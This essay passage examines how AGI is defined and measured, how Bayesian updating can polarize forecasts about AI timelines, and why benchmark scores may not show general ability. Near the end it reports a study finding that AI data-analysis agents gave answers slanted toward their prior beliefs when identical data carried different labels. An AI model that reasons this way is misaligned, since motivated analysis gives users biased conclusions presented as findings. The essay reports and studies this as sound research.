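Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, an examiner might ask the model about the plot of a film it watched last weekend, or expect it to apply a formatting rule agreed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on memory storage. They recall facts quickly, but scored only 40% on retrieval because they lost all the marks for avoiding hallucinations. The framework leaves out physical abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate. A system could therefore reach 100% without meeting OpenAI's definition.

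No 2026 model seems to have a published score. In August, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a November paper, still used the domain scores they tabulated in 2025. The framework is a list of tasks that people assess by hand, so nobody can simply run it on each new release. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it had suitable software around it, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to Astra, although it is a reasonable measure of GPT-5.

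A more basic objection is that psychologists validated these tests on people. A person who can do calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so a few test results reveal a lot about what else that person can do. GPT-5, however, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that researchers need to check separately whether a score on such a test reflects the same ability in AI systems as in people, and whether it predicts the same things. Strictly speaking, even a score of 100% would show only that a system can do the listed tasks. Todd similarly guesses that 100% won't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

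### Ten scores, three totals

Even people who accept the ten domain scores can disagree about how to combine them. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the ordinary average because it lets a strength in one domain make up for a total failure in another. He uses a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

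The number p controls how much a low score lowers the result. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. Setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s over all scores s. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. For a system that scores 90% in one domain and 10% in another, the arithmetic mean is 50%, the geometric mean is 30% and the harmonic mean is 18%.

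For GPT-5, Fourati gets 58%, 16% and 0%. The 58%, his arithmetic mean, is one point higher than the total in the table because it corresponds to a working-memory score of 50% rather than the 40% that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so the geometric mean of its ten scores ought to be zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces the zero with a floor of one millionth. The other nine scores, written as fractions, multiply to about 0.00907. Multiplying that by one millionth and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. The floor barely raises the harmonic mean, which uses the reciprocal of each score. The reciprocal of one millionth is a million, far larger than the other nine terms combined, so the result is about 0.001% and rounds to zero.

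The 16% therefore depends heavily on a number that Fourati chose for mathematical convenience, as repeating the calculation with other floors shows.

| Value substituted for the zero | Geometric mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 0.000001% | 10% |
| 0.0001% (the value behind Fourati's 16%) | 16% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 1% | 39% |

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect, but no memory test could distinguish 0.0001% from 0.1%. His printed formula uses scores from 0 to 100, which would put the floor even lower, at 0.000001%, and the result at 10%. The published figure fits the scale from 0 to 1 that he uses in his appendix.

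Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1, and gives GPT-5 24%. He thinks this is more realistic than 58%, partly because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test that preceded ARC-AGI-3. Versions of the model scored between 10% and 18% on that test. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close at a given time. ARC-AGI-2 scores have also risen greatly since then, with The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listing GPT-5.5 at 85% by April 2026.

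His warning about bottlenecks is more persuasive than his exact figures. He considers a hypothetical GPT-6 that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, the geometric mean from 16% to 55%, and the harmonic mean from 0% to 50%. An observer who thinks one missing ability cripples the whole system would see a breakthrough, while one who uses the arithmetic mean would see slow progress. Which observer is closer to the truth depends on whether something else can make up for the missing ability. A doctor with no long-term memory could not look after patients from week to week unaided, but might manage quite well with excellent notes, and developers now routinely give models notes.

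Hendrycks and colleagues would still reach the same verdict with any of the three means. No domain can score above 100%, so each mean reaches 100% only when every domain does. The choice of mean does affect how close a model seems to AGI, and it can change the verdict for anyone who sets a lower threshold. If the threshold were 90%, a system that scored 100% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage would pass by the arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean would be 25% even with Fourati's floor.

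### Learning new skills

François Chollet judges intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up skills that its training did not cover. He rejects the assumption behind all of these measures, that intelligence is a matter of how well a system performs, because developers can produce a high level of skill by training a model on enormous amounts of relevant material. Similarly, if two students pass the same Finnish exam, one after three months of study and the other after ten years, they have the same skill, but most people would say that the first is better at learning languages.

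An AGI in this sense could learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. AI systems have improved quickly on Chollet's tests meant to measure this ability. According to Aguilera Briones, the best entry in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles. GPT-5.5 reached 85% on the test the following April, and Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 in September. But "any skill" covers far more than puzzles and small games. Aguilera Briones mentions a related worry, that success on the puzzles depends on an aptitude for that kind of puzzle and reveals less about general intelligence than their designers hope. There is no agreed test result that would satisfy Chollet's definition, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues at least name one for theirs.

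### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher in business administration in Mexico, tested how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI by judging the same claim under different definitions. The claim was that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He wrote it himself to represent a common argument from 2023 to 2025, and judged it on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

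| Definition | Verdict on the claim | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than humans at a chosen set of tasks | Yes, if the tasks are broad enough | The claimant chooses the tasks |
| Economic substitution | Undetermined | No evidence that AI could replace most labour |
| Levels of AGI | No | The models rated only as "emerging" |
| Psychometric profile | No | GPT-5 had large gaps, especially in memory |
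| Efficiency of learning | No | The best competition entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 |
| AGI has no single proper definition | No yes-or-no answer | The choice of definition depends on values |

He separates Levels of AGI from looser claims about performance because it explicitly requires breadth, while someone who merely says "better than humans at many tasks" can pick the tasks after seeing the results. The claim is also persuasive partly because "well-educated adult" sounds demanding. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same comparison, but they require a system to match that adult in all ten domains, whereas the claim requires only "many" tasks of the speaker's choosing.

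A defender could reply that the stricter definitions require too much. If a system can do most of an educated adult's paid work, it may seem perverse to withhold the label because it forgets last week's conversation. Aguilera Briones considers this a legitimate argument for choosing one definition over another. He objects only when people choose a definition without saying so and then present the verdict as a discovery about the machine.

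His exercise has serious limits, most of which he acknowledges. He chose the definitions, sorted them into families, wrote the claim and scored everything himself, and nobody else has tested whether they would reach the same verdicts. The only "yes" came from a definition he had reconstructed from popular arguments. The evidence is also dated. Someone repeating the exercise with Astra could no longer justify a "no" under Chollet's definition by citing 24%, and would have to argue, as ARC Prize does, that closed games are too narrow. Nobody has published the new measurements needed for the other rows. Still, his main result doesn't depend on exact scores, because the definitions measure such different things.

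### Definitions and dates

Changing the definition can also move a forecast by decades, or at least appear to. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The combined forecast from 1,714 answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The forecast for full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, drew on 774 answers and gave a 50% chance by 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

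The two definitions behind this 69-year gap are nearly equivalent, though people often cite the gap to show that forecasts depend on the definition. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, or come close. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising and wrote that they didn't know what caused it. Their 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found gaps of more than sixty years. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon, and name one they thought would be among the last to go before they answered the question about full automation. People may find it easier to imagine machines doing "every task" in the abstract than replacing a surgeon or whichever job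 seems hardest.

The form of the question affected the forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Some researchers named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans, and their combined forecast was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. The survey is therefore good evidence that wording affects forecast dates, but little evidence of how much later a truly stricter standard would be met.

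A consistent forecaster must expect a stricter standard for AGI to be met no sooner than a looser one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, applies this to forecasting websites. These sites need questions they can eventually settle, so they name particular tests for an AI to pass. Those tests are narrower than most ideas of AGI, which probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

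### Whether late observers have stricter definitions

Only some early observers have loose definitions of AGI, and only some late observers have strict ones. Among those who fit this pattern, Jensen Huang accepted a short-lived billion-dollar app as enough for AGI, while Gary Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, expects a system to be robust in unfamiliar situations.

Others combine a strict definition with an early date. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. According to Todd, he said in early 2026 that it could arrive in five years. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to its previous annual survey gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That standard leaves out physical work, so it is easier to meet than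 the one in the 2023 survey, but it is far stricter than Huang's. The respondents chose to take part, so they may have been unusually interested in rapid progress.

The opposite combination, a loose definition and a late date, is now almost impossible. Anyone whose definition is loose enough thinks AI has already met it, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas does, and so has no future date to give. As a result, even if definitions and expectations were unrelated at first, people who say "not yet" would now have stricter definitions on average than people who say "already".

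The expected date can also influence the definition. Todd, an early observer, expects AI to transform the economy and perhaps set off an explosion of scientific progress, so he defends a strict definition that reserves the term AGI for a system that could do this. He worries that if people hear that AGI is already here and notice that life is much the same, they will conclude that AGI was never a big deal. A sceptic's expected date and definition can instead both follow from the same theory of intelligence. Someone who thinks that language models lack an essential ingredient of intelligence will expect AGI later and include that ingredient in their definition.

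Nobody seems to have measured how often each of these happens, but definitions clearly don't explain all of the disagreement. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey's question about tasks all had the same definition and still gave a wide range of dates. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree substantially about timelines.

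### Whether the term is still useful

Helen Toner argues that people should stop using the term "AGI" because it no longer gives listeners a roughly shared idea of what is meant. She doesn't object to vagueness itself, since words like "love", "justice" and "freedom" are vague but useful. One person may use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with access to tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and another a conscious machine that works like a brain. They can talk for a long time before noticing that they mean different things. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general but in most ways not at human level.

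One reply is that a vague term can still have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but a man with no hair is bald by any reasonable standard. Similarly, a pocket calculator is clearly not AGI, and a machine that could learn and do every human job better than any person clearly would be. Todd argues this way about the models of early 2026, which he checked against four prominent definitions. These came from *Levels of AGI*, *A Definition of AGI*, OpenAI's charter and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The models failed all four. If every reasonable definition gives the same answer, the term's vagueness doesn't affect the verdict.

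Todd's argument is weakest in its choice of definitions, which are all fairly demanding. Adding Agüera y Arcas's would have produced a "yes". The argument is also harder to make for Astra than for the models Todd had in mind, because nobody has published Astra's AGI score or its place in Levels of AGI. Even a clear "no" wouldn't solve Toner's problem, since three people could agree that Astra is not AGI while each waiting for something different.

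In practice, Todd and Toner largely agree. Todd also recommends naming a specific milestone whenever possible, and both suggest the full automation of AI research. Todd puts the chance of that happening before 2029 at about 25%, a forecast people can dispute without first agreeing on what AGI means.

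## How different starting expectations turn one result into different beliefs

Two people who agree on what a milestone means can still form different beliefs from the same news. To isolate the effect of expectations, let H be the claim that current methods will yield a system able to do most remote jobs by 2030. An early observer gives H a probability of 80% and a late observer gives it 10%, but they agree completely on what "most remote jobs" means. A new model then gets an excellent score on a benchmark of office work.

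### When both observers give the result the same weight

Suppose both observers think the score is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each observer multiplies their odds on H by three. The early observer starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and moves to 12 to 1, or about 92%. The late observer starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and moves to 3 to 9, or 25%.

Neither observer has made a mistake, and they disagree almost as much as before. The late observer's probability for H has risen from 10% to 25%, which may feel to him like a large concession. The early observer sees that he still thinks H is three times as likely to be false as true, even after an excellent result. Her odds on H were 36 times his before the result and still are, because both of them multiplied their odds by the same number.

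More results of the same strength would eventually bring them together.

| Results so far | Early observer | Late observer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| 1 | 92% | 25% | 67 points |
| 2 | 97% | 50% | 47 points |
| 3 | 99% | 75% | 24 points |
| 4 | 99.7% | 90% | 10 points |

This works only if each result adds new evidence. Four benchmarks with similar questions, run on models trained in similar ways, may provide little more evidence than one.

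The gap between two people can also widen when both move in the same direction. Someone who started at 50% would reach 75% after one result, so the gap between that person and the late observer would grow from 40 points to 50. A growing disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either side has misread the evidence.

### When the same result moves them in opposite directions

So far both observers have assumed that the benchmark is sound, meaning that a high score reflects the ability to do office work. We now treat whether it is sound as a second question, V. The table gives the probability of the excellent score in each of the four possible situations.

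| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark sound | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Benchmark unsound | 0.3 | 0.6 |

On a sound benchmark, the score is three times as likely if H is true as if it is false, but on an unsound one it is twice as likely if H is false. The second ratio assumes that developers with weak methods have more reason to tune their models to well-known tests, and that this tuning raises scores on an unsound test.

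Both observers accept all four numbers and agree that H and V are independent. Learning about one would not by itself change their view of the other. But the early observer gives V a probability of 80%, while the late observer gives it 20%.

For the early observer, the calculation runs as follows:

- Probability of the score if H is true: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54
- Probability of the score if H is false: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28
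- Likelihood ratio: 0.54 / 0.28 ≈ 1.93
- Posterior odds: 4 × 1.93 ≈ 7.7 to 1, or about 88.5%

The late observer does the same sums with his own opinion of the benchmark:

- Probability of the score if H is true: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36
- Probability of the score if H is false: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52
- Likelihood ratio: 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69
- Posterior odds: 1/9 × 0.69 ≈ 0.077 to 1, or about 7%

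After one excellent score, her estimate has risen from 80% to 88.5% and his has fallen from 10% to 7%. This is belief polarization, and both of them have followed the rules of probability.

The reason is easier to see if we imagine that each observer divides 1,000 possible worlds among the four situations according to their priors, then keeps only the worlds in which the score occurs.

| Situation | Early: before | Early: after | Late: before | Late: after |
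|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, sound | 640 | 384 | 20 | 12 |
| H true, unsound | 160 | 48 | 80 | 24 |
| H false, sound | 160 | 32 | 180 | 36 |
| H false, unsound | 40 | 24 | 720 | 432 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **488** | **1,000** | **504** |

H is true in 432 of the early observer's 488 remaining worlds, but in only 36 of the late observer's 504. Most of the late observer's worlds began in the bottom row, where a weak system and a bad test often produce high scores.

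With these numbers, people should become more confident in H if they think the benchmark has more than a 3/7 chance (about 43%) of being sound, and less confident if they think the chance is lower. Their initial confidence in H affects how confident they end up, but not whether their confidence rises or falls.

| Prior for H | Posterior if V starts at 80% | Posterior if V starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
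| 80% | 88.5% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 65.9% | 40.9% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 7.1% |

A late observer who trusted the benchmark would have moved up, and an early observer who distrusted it would have moved down. So the observers' different expectations of when AGI will arrive only partly explain the split, which also depends on the late observer being the one who distrusts the test. The middle row shows that two people with identical forecasts can come to disagree after a single result.

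*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives a more extreme case. One person thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, and another thinks it has a 90% chance. They are about to toss a fair coin that has no connection with the event. Despite their disagreement about the event, both give a 50% chance to the claim that the event and heads will either both happen or both fail to happen. Once the coin lands heads, that claim is true exactly when the event happens, so their probabilities for it become 10% and 90%.

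In the benchmark example, the late observer's belief in H falls mainly because of the bottom row of probabilities, 0.3 and 0.6. If a high score on an unsound benchmark were instead uninformative, with a probability of 0.6 whether or not H was true, his belief would rise slightly, from 10% to 11.4%. To justify a fall, he has to believe that a high score on an unsound benchmark is evidence of weak methods, which is a much stronger claim than that the benchmark measures nothing useful.

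The early observer's confidence that the benchmark is sound also rises from 80% to 85%, while the late observer's falls from 20% to under 10%, so they have moved apart on both questions. Each observer now also treats the two questions as connected, because in the worlds that remain for each of them, H is more likely if the benchmark is sound. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows more generally that learning from public information can move people's opinions apart on every issue while making each person's own views more consistent with one another.

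If a trustworthy audit then found the benchmark sound, the late observer would rise to 25% and the early observer to 92%, the same figures as when both took it at face value. If the audit found it unsound, they would fall to 5% and 67%. In both cases they would again move in the same direction, so arguing about the benchmark would be more useful than arguing about 2030.

### Which questions allow polarization

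Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can rationally move people's beliefs in opposite directions. In their first example, two doctors disagree about which of two diseases a patient has. Both see that the patient has high cholesterol, and each becomes more certain of their original diagnosis. If cholesterol depended only on the disease, and the doctors agreed on how, they would share a likelihood ratio, so the result could not move them in opposite directions. But if high cholesterol is typical of one disease when blood sugar is low and of the other when it is high, doctors with different expectations about the patient's blood sugar can reason correctly to opposite conclusions.

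To generalise this, Jern and colleagues drew each problem as a network of arrows from causes to effects. They assumed that two people agree on the network and all its conditional probabilities, and differ only in their priors for the variables with no arrows pointing to them. The two people's beliefs can then move in opposite directions only if some route from those variables to the data bypasses the hypothesis. A benchmark's soundness provides such a route, because it affects the score but not what AI will be able to do by 2030.

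The same networks that allow people's beliefs to move apart after seeing one result also allow them to move closer together, with a believer losing confidence and a sceptic gaining it. Anyone who thinks this convergence is sometimes rational therefore has to accept that polarization is sometimes rational too.

To check that their result did not depend on unusual probabilities, Jern and colleagues assigned probabilities at random in three small networks, running 20,000 trials each time. The simulated people's beliefs moved apart in 4.8% to 11.7% of trials, depending on the network and on how the probabilities were drawn. Polarization is therefore fairly ordinary mathematically, but these figures don't show how often it happens in real arguments, which are not random networks.

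They also ran an experiment with 417 people. Participants saw a chart of how common four invented diseases were, two in each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result pointed to a common disease in the class they already favoured, and the other to a rare disease in the other class. The correct response was to suspect the result for the rare disease and become more certain of their initial judgement. Among participants who were also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% did so, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results named only the classes.

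Without that prompt, people in the same condition were still more likely than the control group to become more certain, but the most common response, at 40%, was to become less certain. People's priors therefore affected their conclusions roughly as Bayes' rule requires, though many individuals reached the wrong conclusion. Nobody had any stake in the invented diseases, so the study is decent evidence that people can polarize without wishful thinking. It can't establish that people arguing about AI polarize for equally good reasons. Jern and colleagues also offer possible rational explanations for the results of older experiments on the death penalty and other heated topics, but they don't claim that these explanations are the true ones.

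### How expectations direct scrutiny

These calculations treat the evidence as fixed, but observers also decide how closely to examine it. The philosopher Kelly argues in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that people examine results that conflict with their beliefs more closely than results that fit them, so they are more likely to find flaws in the conflicting results and to think of other explanations for them. This affects what they should believe, because how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternatives a person knows about.

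Suppose two results arrive in the same week, one favouring H by 3 to 1 and the other counting against it by 3 to 1. At face value they cancel out. But each observer looks closely only at the result they dislike. The late observer discovers that some of the questions behind the favourable result had leaked, and reduces its strength to 1.5 to 1. The early observer discovers that the harness kept losing the model's notes in the unfavourable test, and reduces that result to 1.5 to 1 as well. The early observer's odds become 4 × 3 / 1.5, or 8 to 1, which is 89%. The late observer's become 1/9 × 1.5 / 3, or 1 to 18, which is about 5%.

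Both flaws are real, and exchanging findings would help the observers here. Both results would then have a strength of 1.5 to 1 and cancel again, and the observers would return to 80% and 10%. Exchanging findings would not help in the example about soundness, where they already had the same information and still moved apart.

Kelly distinguishes this kind of scrutiny from dogmatism, which he traces to a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke. The dogmatist reasons that his belief is true, so any evidence against it must be misleading and he may as well ignore it. If he consulted two equally reliable experts who disagreed, he would side with whichever he asked first. A late observer who dismisses a score because AI can't possibly be that close reasons this way. If he dismisses it because the questions leaked, his reason would be just as good coming from an early observer, even though he checked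 for a leak because he doubted the score.

On a milder view, a well-supported belief entitles someone to discount contrary evidence a little. Kelly rejects this too, because the person's final belief would still depend on the order in which the evidence arrived. But the discounting that Jern and colleagues defend gives the same answer in either order, since a later result can also change how much weight an earlier one deserves.

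Uneven scrutiny may be reasonable. Scientists spend far more effort on anomalies than on results their theories already explain, and Kelly thinks they are right to, because attention is limited. But uneven scrutiny leaves people with a biased sample of the considerations they could have found. Someone unaware of this may be reasonable in following the evidence they have, but someone who knows about it should be less confident in beliefs that have probably benefited from it, particularly long-held ones, though Kelly doesn't say how much less. This applies to both sides of the argument about AGI, since anyone who has defended a timeline for a decade has had that long to collect objections to the other side's evidence.

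### When shared evidence has to produce agreement

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two rational people with the same priors can't disagree about the probability of an event if their posteriors for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

Suppose the accountants Rosa and Karim each start by giving a 50% chance to the claim that a model can finish 95% of their department's tasks, and each runs a separate private trial. Rosa's trial favours the claim by 4 to 1, so she announces 80%. Karim's counts against it by 2 to 1, so he announces 33%. Each knows the other started at 50%, so each can work out from the announced figure how strong the other's evidence was. Combining the two trials gives odds of 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, so both move to 67%. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists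 Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describing another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

The early and late observers don't meet Aumann's first condition, because their priors differ. When she announces 92%, he can work out that she started at 80% and multiplied her odds by three. But he had already multiplied his own odds by three because of the same score, so her opinion gives him no new evidence.

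A common prior would not guarantee agreement either. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that each updates by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that each updates only on truths. Lederman constructs cases in which people share a prior, update correctly, know each other's opinions and still disagree, because one of these four facts is not common knowledge. Public arguments about AGI fall well short of these conditions. Hardly anyone assigns a probability to a claim as definite as H, and a listener who suspects that Jensen Huang is promoting Nvidia's chips cannot infer the evidence behind his announcement.

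Enough shared evidence can also lead people with different priors to similar beliefs. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem of this kind in 1962. It requires that two people see the same growing stream of evidence, that this evidence eventually settles every question at issue, and that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Each should then be certain that their opinions will become arbitrarily close. Nielsen and Stewart object that the condition about zero probabilities already assumes a good deal of agreement, and that rationality doesn't require people to meet it. The theorem also describes what happens as evidence accumulates indefinitely, so it may not help someone who has to make a decision next year.

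In the benchmark example, neither observer has ruled anything out, but the evidence may never settle the question. Suppose new benchmarks keep appearing without end, either all sound or all unsound, and models get excellent scores on 60% of them. The table of probabilities gives that same rate whether H is true and the benchmarks are sound or H is false and they are unsound. The early observer's priors for these two situations were 64% and 4%, so she ends up at 16 to 1 in favour of H, or 94%. The late observer's were 2% and 72%, so he ends up at 1 to 36, or under 3%. They will make identical predictions about the next benchmark, and no number of further scores will bring them to agree on H.

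Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about what the evidence means can be enough to cause lasting disagreement. Each person may be nearly certain of eventually learning the truth and also nearly certain that the other person won't. Their opinions can be close for a long time before they separate. Whether this happens depends on the form of the uncertainty. In their main example, lasting disagreement can occur when people give extreme surprises a relatively high probability, but not when that probability shrinks as fast as in a normal distribution (a bell curve). Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, similarly finds that people who disagree about the bias in public information can remain polarized however much of it they receive.

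More of the same evidence can also eventually weaken the conclusion it seemed to support. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Finding radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but finding it everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments were faulty. A late observer may similarly take a long run of near-perfect scores as a sign that the tests are faulty.

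The observers can resolve their disagreement with evidence that doesn't depend on whether a benchmark is sound, such as a count of the remote jobs that AI is doing. H also has a deadline, so by the end of 2030 both observers should be able to see whether such a system exists. People could disagree indefinitely about a claim without a deadline, such as "Current methods will one day produce AGI."

### What correct updating rules out

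Different priors can help explain people's reactions to a result only because they can't justify every reaction. Bayes' rule forbids several patterns of belief change, whatever a person's starting point. For example, Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green, which no set of priors can justify.

The same rule applies to the late observer. Since an excellent score lowers his probability of H from 10% to 7%, a poor score would have to raise it, to about 13%. He gives the excellent score a 50.4% chance beforehand, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is the 10% he started with. A sceptic who would have treated a poor score as more evidence that AI is overhyped can't use this calculation to justify becoming more sceptical after a good one. The early observer must likewise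 drop from 80% to about 72% after a poor score.

People should therefore not be able to predict which way their own opinions will drift. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, points out that real opinions often do drift predictably, as when people sort themselves into ideological camps. Suppose an engineer is about to join an AI company and expects that working there will move her from 40% to 70% on H. If she thinks the evidence she meets there will justify the move, she should be at 70% already. If she doesn't, she expects to become biased. *Rational Polarization* argues that such drift is irrational under standard Bayesian theory whatever background beliefs people bring, so Jern and colleagues' explanation cannot cover it. The paper concludes that the standard theory is too strict and that predictable polarization can be rational.

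Critics who trust a benchmark less once AI has beaten it are not necessarily moving the goalposts. A late observer might give H a 10% probability and the benchmark an 80% chance of being sound. An excellent score should then lower his trust in the benchmark to about 63%, because he expected a lower score from a sound test. But the same calculation raises his probability of H to almost 18%, so his priors don't justify abandoning the test while leaving his forecast unchanged.

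These checks work only if someone recorded the priors beforehand. Once the result is known, almost any belief can be justified by choosing a suitable prior. An observer who says "5%" after a result with a likelihood ratio of 3 is consistent if he started at 1.7%, but nobody can tell whether he did. Extreme priors also limit how much evidence can change a belief. A person who began at one in a million would need 13 independent results of that strength to get past 50%, and no evidence could move a person who began at zero.

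A final opinion also doesn't show how someone reached it. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, examines this problem in AI systems that analyse data. Yang first measured which claims four systems found likely, then gave them identical figures under different labels. For example, the same medical records were presented as a study of alcohol or of COVID-19 vaccines. Across 1,800 runs, the systems were most likely to answer yes when the label matched what they already believed. An honest analyst with a strong prior belief and a biased one looking for support could give the same answers, so Yang also examined how the systems reached theirs, including whether they ran more analyses when the data contradicted their beliefs. Some did, most clearly in the medical task. Studying human observers in the same way would require a record of which results they checked closely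 and which they accepted at once.

### Whether a prior needs a justification

Bayes' rule determines how someone should update a prior but places almost no limits on the prior itself. Critics think this is too permissive. They argue that two observers with the same evidence can't both be rational if one is at 80% and the other at 10%, and that updating correctly from a bad prior only carries the error forward. The strict version of this objection is the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational attitude to a claim. In the Bayesian form that Lederman discusses, there is one correct prior from which everybody should update, so at least one of the two observers would have made a mistake before the benchmark score appeared.

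One reply is that 80% and 10% are priors only with respect to this score. Each observer reached their figure after years of reading papers, using models and watching earlier forecasts fail, and they did not read and watch the same things. Even a strict believer in uniqueness can accept different opinions that come from different evidence. But if the late observer's 10% summarises evidence, so does the early observer's 80%, and each should move some way towards the other's figure on hearing it, as Rosa and Karim did. People who cite their experience to defend a forecast can't consistently ignore the forecasts of others who are equally experienced.

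Another reply is that nobody knows how to find the one correct prior. For H, one person might start from the long history of failed predictions that human-level AI was a few years away, and another from how often AI has recently beaten tests sooner than their designers expected. Both starting points are sensible, but they lead to very different priors. Subjective Bayesians accept some freedom in choosing a prior, although Lederman notes that many of them still expect people with similar training to share priors about their own subject.

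The economist Stephen Morris, whom Lederman quotes, argues that apparently rational people must have different priors, because they openly disagree all the time and Aumann's theorem would make this impossible if their priors were the same. Lederman answers that this conclusion also depends on the other assumptions in Aumann's proof, which real scientists and jurors may well not satisfy. The existence of well-informed people on both sides of the AGI debate therefore proves neither that more than one starting point is rational nor that any is irrational.

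Consistency is a low standard, since someone can update flawlessly for years and be badly wrong throughout. But observers can defend a prior without settling whether there is only one correct one. They can state it before a result arrives and give reasons for it that don't depend on that result. Others can also judge them on their earlier forecasts. If half of the things an observer rated at 10% happened, that is a good reason to distrust the observer's next 10%, however carefully they update from it.

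## Why a passed test persuades some observers and not others

In the benchmark example, the late observer doubted only whether the test was sound. A real test depends on several assumptions that people can doubt, and anyone who takes a high score as proof of a general ability has to accept all of them.

### From a score to an ability

An observer who infers a general ability from a test score assumes that the model didn't see the answers beforehand and that its developers didn't tune it to the test. The test must also have construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is said to measure. The ability must then transfer to open-ended work, where nobody sets a clear goal or tells the model when it has finished.

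Test-makers can prevent most leaks by keeping the questions private, but tuning is harder to stop. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the test that Astra later saturated, describes how developers could tune a model to the two earlier ARC tests. They could ask a model to invent puzzles in the public format, solve them and check the solutions automatically. They could then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the cycle, potentially for millions of puzzles. Very little in the test would still be new to the model, even though no private question had leaked.

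In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe giving Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzle grids as bare numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the colour code of the public puzzles, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC material in training. Knowing the colour code isn't enough to solve a puzzle, and they couldn't tell whether Google had intended this exposure or how much it raised the score.

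Even a test without leaks can fail to measure general intelligence. Chollet and colleagues also describe a network with 7 million parameters and no general pretraining that scored 45% on the first ARC test. GPT-4o scored 5%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), but it could write essays and computer programs, so the small network's higher score doesn't show that it had more general intelligence.

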